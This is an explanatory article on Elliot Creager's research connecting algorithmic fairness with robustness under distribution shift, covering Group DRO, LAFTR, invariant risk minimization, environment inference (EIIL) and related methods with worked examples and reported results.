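# Elliot Creager on how algorithmic fairness connects to robustness under distribution shift

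## Group fairness, distribution shift and Creager's first work on fair representations (2018–2019)

Elliot Creager is an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he has worked since 2023 on making machine learning reliable and fair. Since 2020 he has argued that research on fairness between groups of people often uses the same methods, under different names, as research on models that keep working when their data change.

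Algorithmic fairness is the technical study of discrimination in automated decisions. Typically, a credit model might turn down reliable borrowers more often in one ethnic group than in another. Work on group fairness compares statistics such as approval rates or error rates across demographic groups, which are defined by a sensitive attribute (race, sex, age). Models that score well in testing often fail in use, and research on robustness studies this broader problem. Creager connects the two problems in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a set of lecture slides from 2024, but attributes only "some" unfairness to a failure to generalize.

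### Distribution shift and the Waterbirds example

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Learning theory supports this recipe as long as the examples a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given inputs, stays fixed. For example, a clinic's patients may get older while a given scan still calls for the same diagnosis. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, as when a pattern of card payments that used to be innocent becomes a sign of fraud. Under subpopulation shift,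 the proportions of groups within the data change, so a group that was rare in training may be common in use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* and found that they helped with some types of subpopulation shift but not others.

A small image dataset called Waterbirds makes the problem easy to see. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each kind sits on its matching background, which gives the group sizes listed in *ExMap* (2024):

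| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background in the Waterbirds images is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not reliably in use. A model that classified only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It would score 50% on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025).

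Relying on such features is called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One network in their survey appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. They also apply the idea to fairness, using the example of a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. The tool favored men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the names of women's colleges still indicated gender. Like Creager, they attribute only some unfair decisions to shortcuts.

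Average accuracy is a poor way to detect these problems. Suppose a model correctly classifies every image in the two large Waterbirds groups and half of the 240 images in the two small ones. Its accuracy is then 97.5% overall (4,555 + 120 = 4,675 of 4,795 images) but 50% on the minority images. If the 120 errors included all 56 waterbirds on land, the average would be the same, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, would be zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) holds more generally that aggregate scores are poor indicators of how reliable a model is.

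### Training for the worst group

If the average is the problem, one remedy is to stop minimizing it. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over g of L(θ, g)

where L(θ, g) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The maximum buys more than it might seem to. Any test set that mixes the same four groups, in whatever proportions, has an expected loss that is a weighted average of the four group losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A low maximum therefore covers every possible change in the proportions. It offers no such guarantee for a fifth group that was absent from training.

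The algorithm works online, one example (or small batch) at a time, and keeps a weight q(g) for each group, with the weights summing to 1. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to q(g).

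If the four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to 0.29, while a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 barely changes the weights. Over many steps, groups with persistently high loss gain the most weight, and their images come to have the largest effect on the model. An earlier version of the method switched to the worst group at every iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that their gradual update converges for convex losses.

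Large networks, however, can fit every training image perfectly. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the maximum is as small as the average and Group DRO has nothing left to improve. To prevent this, Group DRO needs strong regularization (a heavy penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early).

It also needs the group label g of each training example, because it computes a loss and updates a weight for each group. The model needs no group label at test time. On Waterbirds, the researchers already had the labels because they had chosen the backgrounds. With data about people, the group label may be someone's race or sex, and Creager lists missing demographic information among the main difficulties of fairness work.

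### Three fairness criteria

Group fairness is measured with its own statistics. Let A be a sensitive attribute with values 0 and 1, Y the true label, Ŷ the model's binary prediction, and R the score from which Ŷ is derived.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds requires the same error rate in both groups among people with the same true label:

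P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Group sufficiency requires that a given score imply the same chance of a positive label in both groups:

E[Y | R = r, A = 0] = E[Y | R = r, A = 1], for every score r

These criteria can easily conflict. If half the loan applicants in group 0 would repay and a fifth of those in group 1 would, a perfect predictor approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other. It therefore violates demographic parity while satisfying equalized odds and group sufficiency. To reach parity, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't. Another conflict arises when predictors are imperfect. Calibration, a stricter relative of group sufficiency, requires that applicants with a score of r in either group repay with probability exactly r. Creager points to two well-known proofs that calibration is incompatible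 with certain parity-based criteria. Choosing a criterion is partly a question of values, which mathematics can't settle.

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note that the third formula is closely related to the condition behind invariant risk minimization (IRM), a robustness method in which hospitals or data sources take the place of demographic groups. They use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably in that paper.

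### An adversary for the sensitive attribute (2018)

Creager came to the subject from the fairness side, as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider a company that sells its data to others, who use it to build predictors. Some buyers won't care about fairness, and some may want to discriminate. The company can't supervise them, but it can control the form of the data. The aim is therefore to replace each person's data with a representation, a list of numbers, that supports useful predictions but doesn't let anyone build a very unfair predictor.

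Their model, LAFTR, has four parts, all neural networks:

- an encoder, which turns a person's data X into a representation Z;
- a classifier, which predicts the label Y from Z;
- a decoder, which reconstructs X from Z and the sensitive attribute;
- an adversary, which tries to recover the sensitive attribute A from Z.

Training uses a single objective:

L = α · (classification loss) + β · (reconstruction loss) + γ · (adversary's score)

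The encoder, classifier and decoder take a step to lower L, then the adversary takes a step to raise it, and the two steps repeat. The weights α, β and γ set how much accuracy, reconstruction and fairness count in L.

An adversary's success at guessing group membership can be used to bound the gap in approval rates between groups. For demographic parity, its score is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, minus 1. The bank in the earlier example approves 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a gap of 0.3. An adversary could copy the bank's classifier and guess "group 0" for everyone approved and "group 1" for everyone else. It would be right about 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, for a score of 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, the same as the gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well as one that copies the classifier, so its score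 is an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. For equalized odds the adversary also receives the true label, and a similar argument applies. In practice the adversary is a network of limited size, and if it falls short of the optimum, the bound it gives is too low.

The adversarial part came from domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model trained on one data source to another where labels are scarce or missing. Ganin and colleagues had trained encoders against an adversary that tries to predict which source an example came from. If the adversary can't predict the source, the sources look alike in the representation, and a classifier trained on one is more likely to work on the other. In 2016 Edwards and Storkey replaced the data sources with demographic groups. Madras and colleagues describe this history themselves, and their theory is also connected to domain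 adaptation, because their ceiling depends on a distance between groups that matches, up to a constant factor, one that researchers in that field already used. Their main change was to the adversary's loss. The earlier loss could give the adversary a misleading training signal when one group was much larger than the other, so they averaged within each group first. Group DRO also replaces one overall average with averages by group.

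Their main experiment used insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70, and the original label was whether a patient had a nonzero Charlson index, a measure of the risk of death in the next several years. After training the encoder, they froze it and discarded the rest of the model. To simulate a buyer indifferent to fairness, they then trained a classifier on the representation, with no fairness term, for each of the ten most common condition groups in the claims. Each classifier predicted whether a patient had filed a claim in that group that year. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates between the age groups plus the gap in false negative rates.

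LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. Compared with a classifier trained directly on the raw data, it reduced the gap from 0.419 to 0.199 on one task but only from 0.020 to 0.019 on another. Madras and colleagues put the average reduction at about 20%, though their task-by-task figures average about 40%. Accuracy fell only slightly. A network regularized to be fair on the original label did no better on the new tasks, on average, than one trained without regard to fairness, which is good evidence that the constraint has to act on the representation. The LAFTR representation still contained some information about age, since a new network predicted a patient's age group from it correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a representation trained without fairness and about 74% for always choosing the larger group.

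The experiment tested transfer only between labels, with patients from the same dataset throughout, so the results don't show how the representation would perform at a different insurer or with a different mix of ages. Creager later told students that fair predictors, like ordinary ones, can fail under distribution shift.

### Choosing the sensitive attribute later (2019)

LAFTR leaves the prediction task open but fixes the sensitive attribute during training. An owner who removed age and then learned that a buyer needed fairness by sex would have to retrain the model. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) lets users choose the sensitive attributes after training. Its model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. The code has one slot for each sensitive attribute.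 The training objective rewards each slot for predicting its own attribute, and penalizes statistical dependence between the slots and between each slot and the rest of the code. A user who wants demographic parity by sex deletes the slot for sex or fills it with noise. For a combination of attributes, such as women over 60, the user deletes the slots for both sex and age. This step doesn't require the sensitive attributes themselves, but it works only for attributes that had labels in training.

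*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) had already reported that predictions tend to be fairer when the representation they are built on separates the factors behind the data more cleanly. On synthetic images in which an object's shape correlated with its position, deleting the part of the representation that encoded shape almost eliminated the parity gap for predictions of position and reduced accuracy only slightly. Competing autoencoders reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

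The method had more difficulty with real data. In statistics for 1,994 neighborhoods, the sensitive attributes correlated with one another, and the method was generally more accurate than its rivals but did not beat them on every combination of attributes. On a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, it balanced accuracy and fairness well for many subgroups, but for some it found no solution with a small gap. Creager and colleagues concede that no model they tried was robust across all subgroups in real data. They name robustness to distribution shift as one direction for further work, since fairness researchers have to learn from data that may undersample some groups and record past discrimination against them.

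## The 2020 argument that both fields match the same statistics across groups

LAFTR took one technique from research on distribution shift. In October 2020, *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, compared about a dozen methods. Some came from fairness and the rest mainly from domain generalization, where researchers train a model on several labeled environments so that it performs well in an unseen one. They argued that researchers in both fields want models that are "robust to changes across domains or population groups". Most of the methods either equalize a chosen statistic across the values of a variable e or improve its worst value. The variable e is the environment, such as a hospital, in domain generalization and the sensitive attribute in fairness. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel published a revised version of the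 paper in 2021 as *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

### The comparison table

These are the table's main rows. Creager and his coauthors added the last one in the 2021 version.

| Statistic | Group labels needed? | Robustness method | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, equal in every group | Yes | REx | Fairness risk measures |
| Average loss in the worst group | Yes | Group DRO | (blank) |
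| Average loss under the worst reweighting of the data | No | DRO | Fairness without demographics |
| Label rate given the representation, equal in every group | Yes | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| Prediction given the true label, equal in every group | Yes | Conditional adversarial training | Equalized odds |

**Equal average loss.** Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), add to ERM a penalty equal to a constant β times the variance of the environments' average losses. At β = 0 the method is plain ERM, and as β grows, equality counts for more. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two environments and another has 0.45 in both. ERM selects the first model because its mean loss is lower (0.40 versus 0.45), while REx with a large enough β selects the second. In fairness, Williamson and Menon adapted a risk measure from finance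 to equalize loss across demographic groups. A drawback of this criterion is that it can hurt the better-off group, whose loss more than doubles in the example.

**Worst-case loss.** Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the loss under the least favorable distribution q within a set distance of the training distribution p. In practice, it weights each training example by q/p and chooses the weights that raise the loss most. It needs no group labels, which made it attractive for fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues applied it to a system whose users may leave if it serves their group badly, and Lahoti and colleagues trained a second model to choose the weights. Group DRO had no fairness counterpart in the table.

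Li and colleagues trained representations against an adversary so that, among examples with the same label, the representation carries no information about the environment. LAFTR had taken much the same approach to equalized odds, which requires equal predictions across groups given the label, by giving its adversary the true label.

The full table also has three rows that list a fairness method with no robustness counterpart. One is multicalibration, which requires calibrated scores in every subgroup that an algorithm can efficiently identify. Creager and his coauthors suggested the blanks as directions for future work.

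Almost any group criterion can be written as "make this statistic equal across e", so sharing that format is little evidence of a connection between the two fields. The argument depends on how closely the fairness and robustness criteria in each row match, and the closest match is between IRM and group sufficiency.

### How invariant risk minimization works

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with a network that tells cows from camels by the landscape, a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. Researchers usually shuffle their data together before training, which Arjovsky and colleagues argue discards useful evidence. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is an unreliable clue. IRM therefore keeps data from different environments, such as the two countries, separate.

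The model has two parts, a representation Φ that turns an input x into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Under the usual loss functions, the optimal classifier outputs the average label given the features, so the requirement becomes:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂], for every feature value h and every pair of environments

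Creager and colleagues call this the environment invariance constraint. Useless features can satisfy it. For example, if the label is equally common in every environment, a representation that maps every input to the same value meets the constraint. IRM therefore also minimizes the prediction loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small regression problem. A cause X₁ produces the label Y, and Y produces an effect X₂:

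Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The cause X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Only the regression on the cause is both invariant and useful, and it keeps working if X₂ later changes for unrelated reasons. ERM on the pooled data produces a model that relies heavily on X₂. Minimizing the loss of the worst environment doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimizing any such average also produces a model that relies on X₂.

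Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time the features change. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a single number that multiplies every prediction and stays fixed at 1 during training. The derivative shows whether multiplying the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the fixed classifier isn't optimal there and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Fixing w doesn't restrict the model in principle, because the representation Φ can absorb any rescaling.

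### Why the constraint on a score is group sufficiency

Suppose a bank gives every loan applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.4, and that each of two groups has 100 applicants at each score. They repay at these rates:

| Score | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the groups are two branches of the bank, they are environments, and the invariance constraint fails at h = 0.8 because the label rates there are 0.9 and 0.7. If the groups are men and women, group sufficiency fails at a score of 0.8 by the same 20 points. When Φ(x) is a single score, the two conditions are the same equation, with R and A in group sufficiency replacing Φ(x) and e in the invariance constraint.

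The penalty detects this failure, but the average loss does not. With squared loss, the derivative in each group is twice the average of score × (score − label). It is −0.08 in group 0, where multiplying every score by 1.1 would be best, and +0.08 in group 1, where the best multiplier is 0.9. These derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the scores as they are. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, so the penalty is 0.0128.

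Creager and colleagues conclude that the IRMv1 penalty minimizes the group sufficiency gap when the representation is a single score and the environments are sensitive groups. They present it as the first way to optimize this criterion directly for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The claim that the penalty minimizes the gap is somewhat too strong, because the penalty depends on only one number per group. If the repayment rates at a score of 0.4 change to 20% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, the errors at the two scores offset each other within each group, and the penalty is exactly zero. The groups still differ by 40 points at 0.4 and by 20 at the other score.

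In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found a related weakness. They constructed a model that matches the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data and the ERM solution on the rest of the input space. Its penalty is close to zero because few training examples fall in the region where it matches the ERM solution. If the test data lie far enough from the training data, most of them fall in that region, and the model fails much as ERM would.

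Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that ordinary training tends to produce group sufficiency without a special method. For squared loss, the sufficiency gap is at most four times the square root of the model's excess loss over the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. In the loan example, the gap is how far the repayment rate at a given score moves once the group is known, averaged over all applicants. In the first version of that example, knowing the group would reduce the loss by 0.005, so the gap can't exceed about 0.28, and it is in fact 0.05. Their experiments on census and pretrial data also found that ERM scores came fairly close to group sufficiency, even when the score did not use the group. But when groups differ in how common the positive label is, the same training violates demographic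 parity and generally equalized odds too. Liu and colleagues infer that people should accept calibration as their fairness criterion only where they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

IRM therefore corresponds to the fairness criterion that ERM already favors. Its penalty can add the most where the theorem guarantees little, for example when the model's excess loss is large because the features omit relevant information about the group, or when the model is used on a different distribution from the one on which its loss was measured, which the bound does not cover.

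Later researchers also connected invariance to fairness. In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) designed an invariance method for both fairness and domain generalization, whose guarantees require sufficiently diverse training environments. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats the invariance constraint as a fairness notion under group sufficiency. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) cautions that applying invariance methods directly to fairness is not straightforward.

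### How each field chooses its statistic

Creager and colleagues point out that the two fields choose the statistic on different grounds, which the table doesn't show. In domain generalization the choice depends on the test distribution on which the model should work, while in fairness it depends on a norm suited to the context.

The regression problem with X₁ and X₂ shows how the choice of method depends on the expected shift. Predicting Y from its cause gives a squared loss of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the noise differs. Requiring equal losses would rule out the one useful predictor that is invariant, so someone who expects noise levels to vary should choose IRM over REx. In fairness, by contrast, a bank cannot decide whether to equalize approval rates or error rates by forecasting the future distribution.

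The two choices can coincide. Creager and colleagues imagine a hospital that serves two populations during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first most patients from one population are sick and most from the other are well, so a model can diagnose fairly accurately by recognizing which population a patient belongs to. Later the outbreak moves and the pattern reverses. The model may now do worse than chance, and its errors depend on the patient's population. Removing the spurious feature, population membership, would fix both problems. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) contains a mathematical version, in which a spurious feature's relation to the label differs between two environments. Equalized odds and calibration across environments conflict in general, but in this case both require a linear classifier to give the spurious feature no weight.

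Better generalization may not fix unfairness that has another cause. For example, a model can predict the wrong quantity equally well on every test distribution. Creager and colleagues warn against "solutionism" that ignores a system's social setting, and they cite work by Obermeyer and colleagues on a health-care algorithm whose racial bias came from the choice of variable to predict.

### A test on toxic comments

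Creager also coauthored *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, November 2020), which tested whether IRM makes a filter for toxic comments fairer. The experiment used about 450,000 comments from news sites, which annotators had marked for toxicity and for the identities discussed. The annotators had labeled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A filter trained on such data may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

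For each of four identities, the researchers built two training environments and a test environment. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the identity. The identity appeared in 80% of the toxic comments in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment. These proportions come from Colored MNIST, a test in the original IRM paper that uses handwritten digits with color as the spurious feature. On that dataset, ERM scored 17% and IRM scored 66.9%.

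Both toxicity models were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces from a text. They differed only in the IRM penalty. These are the averages over ten runs on the test environment, with ERM before the arrow and IRM after it:

| Identity | OOD accuracy (%) | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Demographic-parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
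| Black | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

The equalized-odds gap is the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. It fell for all four identities, but barely for neurodiverse people, where accuracy also did not improve. IRM lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on data like the training set.

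The demographic parity gap for LGBTQ comments was the only result that clearly got worse, but the increase was smaller than the IRM figure's standard deviation of 3.2 points. Parity is also a poor measure here, because 10% of the comments about the identity in the test environment are toxic and 90% of the others are, so a perfect filter would have a parity gap of 80 points. The small gaps in the table partly reflect classification mistakes. Accuracy and equalized odds are not independent evidence either, because relying on identity worsens both when the correlation is reversed.

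The accuracy gains were modest. Guessing would score 50%, and Adragna and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 80.3%, the accuracy of a classifier they trained and tested on comments that mentioned no identity. For the three identities where IRM helped, it closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between ERM and that ceiling.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers added an explicit identity marker to each comment's embedding. ERM's test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 1.5 to 6, so IRM was using identity less, as intended, but was still using it.

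IRM appears to have used comment length instead. Adragna and colleagues replaced the sentence embeddings with simple word embeddings, either summed or averaged over the comment, and kept the identity marker. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of words, so the two differ only in magnitude. With sums, IRM scored 62.3% on the test environment. With averages, it fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and did no better on data like the training set. ERM fell to 12.0%, about what a filter would score using only identity. Length is a plausible explanation, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because averaging also shrinks all the inputs, which makes it harder for a regularized model to use the words at all, and because the main experiment used different embeddings.

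If the explanation is right, the filter learned a feature that was stable in both training environments but has little to do with toxicity. Adragna and colleagues expect it to work less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. Two environments drawn from the same news comments share many accidental regularities, and IRM can't distinguish those from causes.

The researchers also used the test distribution to tune both models. They tried 50 random settings for each, discarded those that overfit, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on data resembling the training set and on the test data. Someone deploying a filter wouldn't have examples from the future distribution to tune on, so the figures overstate how well both IRM and ERM would perform in use.

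The experiment also did not test the link between IRM and group sufficiency. Its environments were collections of comments with different correlations, not demographic groups, and it measured equalized odds and demographic parity instead of sufficiency. The researchers could build those collections only because they had identity labels for every comment. They suggest that sub-forums on a site such as Reddit might serve as natural environments, but they did not test this idea.

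## Inferring groups without labels: EIIL, Group DRO and JTT (2021)

The experiment on toxic comments relied on identity labels for every comment, and few datasets have anything comparable, partly because of law and privacy. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) that the European Union's data protection regulation sets extra conditions on collecting characteristics such as race. A US rule generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair-lending law. Even where a company may ask about sensitive attributes, they can be difficult to define, as Creager and colleagues note. Robustness researchers often have many recorded attributes but don't know which to use. For example, a hospital may record the scanner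 and the department behind every image, but it is unclear which of these would make useful environments.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel's 2021 method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), creates the environments from the training data. Their comparison table gives EIIL its own row, with entries in both the robustness and fairness columns.

### Searching for the worst-case groups

EIIL's main idea comes from fairness research. A researcher who doesn't know which groups matter can still train for the worst grouping the data allow. DRO does this, but some of the high-loss examples it emphasizes are merely mislabeled.

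Lahoti and colleagues therefore look for errors that share a pattern. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), two models train in turn. The learner predicts the label y from the features x. The adversary receives both x and y and outputs a number f between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of each of the n examples:

weight of example i = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

Training adjusts the adversary to raise the learner's weighted loss and adjusts the learner to lower it. The adversary in the experiments was linear, so it could raise the weights across a broad region of the data but couldn't single out scattered mistakes.

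Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On US census records, ARL raised the AUC of the smallest group from 0.875 to 0.942 without using group labels, even for tuning. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the AUC of the worst-off group fell from 0.674 to 0.658. They suspect that noisy labels caused the drop, and they found that race was harder to predict from the other data in COMPAS than in the census records.

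EIIL keeps the search for worst-case groups but divides the training set once instead of reweighting continually. Any method that needs environments can then use that division.

### How EIIL divides the data

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Freeze it. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the frozen model as large as possible, then draw each example's environment from its final probability.
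3. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, with IRM or Group DRO.

IRM looks for the model with the smallest penalty on fixed environments. Step 2 uses the same penalty the other way round:

maximize over q: Σₑ | d/dw [ (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ] | at w = 1

Here Φ is the frozen reference model, qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e, and w multiplies the model's outputs, as in IRMv1. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but saw no benefit.

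With the usual logistic loss, the penalty in this formula is largest when all the correct predictions are in one environment and all the errors are in the other. A slightly larger multiplier makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and raises it on misclassified ones. These opposite effects cancel when both kinds of example are in the same environment. The gradual search may stop before it reaches the best split.

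Errors are useful here because models learn shortcuts. If a model classifies birds by their background, the background matches the bird in the examples it gets right and doesn't match in the ones it gets wrong. A learner that has to do well on both groups can't rely on the background. For binary features, Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label violates the invariance constraint as much as possible.

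### The calculation on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST makes the difference between supplied and inferred environments easy to calculate. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, then colored the digits so that color agreed with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set, the same proportions as in the toxicity experiment. In the pooled training data, color predicts the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so ERM learns color.

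Suppose red usually goes with label 1. These are the shares of images with label 1:

| Environment | Red images | Green images |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied, 80% agreement | 80% | 20% |
| Supplied, 90% agreement | 90% | 10% |
| Inferred, color agrees with label | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred, color disagrees with label | 0% | 100% |

For a model that uses only color, the group sufficiency gap is the difference between the two environments in each column, averaged over the two colors:

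Supplied: ½ (|0.8 − 0.9| + |0.2 − 0.1|) = 0.1
Inferred: ½ (|1 − 0| + |0 − 1|) = 1

The maximum possible gap is 1, so the inferred environments give IRM much stronger evidence against color. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so IRM can keep it.

A gap of 1 doesn't guarantee a useful split. Putting every image with label 1 in one environment and the rest in the other would also give a gap of 1, but the label would then be constant within each environment, so no useful feature could satisfy the invariance constraint. The IRM penalty rules this split out on Colored MNIST. For a color model fitted by ERM, each environment would contain the same mix of 85% correct and 15% wrong predictions, and their effects would cancel to give a penalty of zero.

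### Test results

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four datasets. The last column gives the most informative comparison for each:

| Dataset and measure (%) | ERM | EIIL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | IRM with supplied environments: 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | Group DRO with true labels: 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | Group DRO with true labels: 69.8 |
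| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | ARL: 61.3 |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the supplied environments, by about one standard deviation across runs. Label noise limits any model that ignores color to about 75% accuracy, and a model trained on images without color reached 72.6%. ARL scored only 20.7%. Learning from Failure, which also reweights examples using a deliberately biased first model, scored 90.0% on the test set but 15.0% on the training set. It had learned to predict the opposite of what color indicated in training, which matched the test set because the correlation was reversed there.

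On Waterbirds, EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most images from the two minority groups ended up in the same inferred environment. The reference model was trained for one pass through the data, and longer training worked less well. Creager and colleagues suspect that a network learns easy features, such as the background, first. A fully trained network also makes almost no training errors, so the search for environments has little to work with. EIIL's extra steps lengthened training from 4.716 to 4.737 hours.

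**Adult-Confounded** is a resampled version of Adult, a dataset of 48,842 US census records from 1994 used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black. In the original training data, high earners make up 31% of non-Black men, 19% of Black men, 11% of non-Black women and 6% of Black women. The researchers resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women in the training set were high earners, regardless of race, and reversed these figures in the test set. A model that predicted income from sex alone would be 94% accurate on the training set and 6% accurate on the test set.

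The researchers also ran an ablation to find which part of EIIL produced its large lead over ARL on this dataset. Even without the IRM penalty, EIIL gives each environment equal total weight, so examples in the smaller one count for more. This reweighting alone reached 69.2% test accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the full method and 17.6% for IRM with randomly chosen environments. Finding the right environments therefore accounts for most of the improvement over ERM. EIIL also matched the calibration curves of the four sex and race groups more closely than ARL did, so it moved toward group sufficiency without group labels in training. In the ablation runs, however, the full method's training accuracy was 68.7%, 11 points below its test accuracy. It may have partly learned the reverse of the training correlation, though a different mix of incomes in the test set could also explain the difference.

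### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, published a simpler method, JTT, at the same conference. It also has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes, T, and collect the training examples it misclassifies.
2. Train a second model with ERM on a dataset that contains each misclassified example λ times and every other example once.

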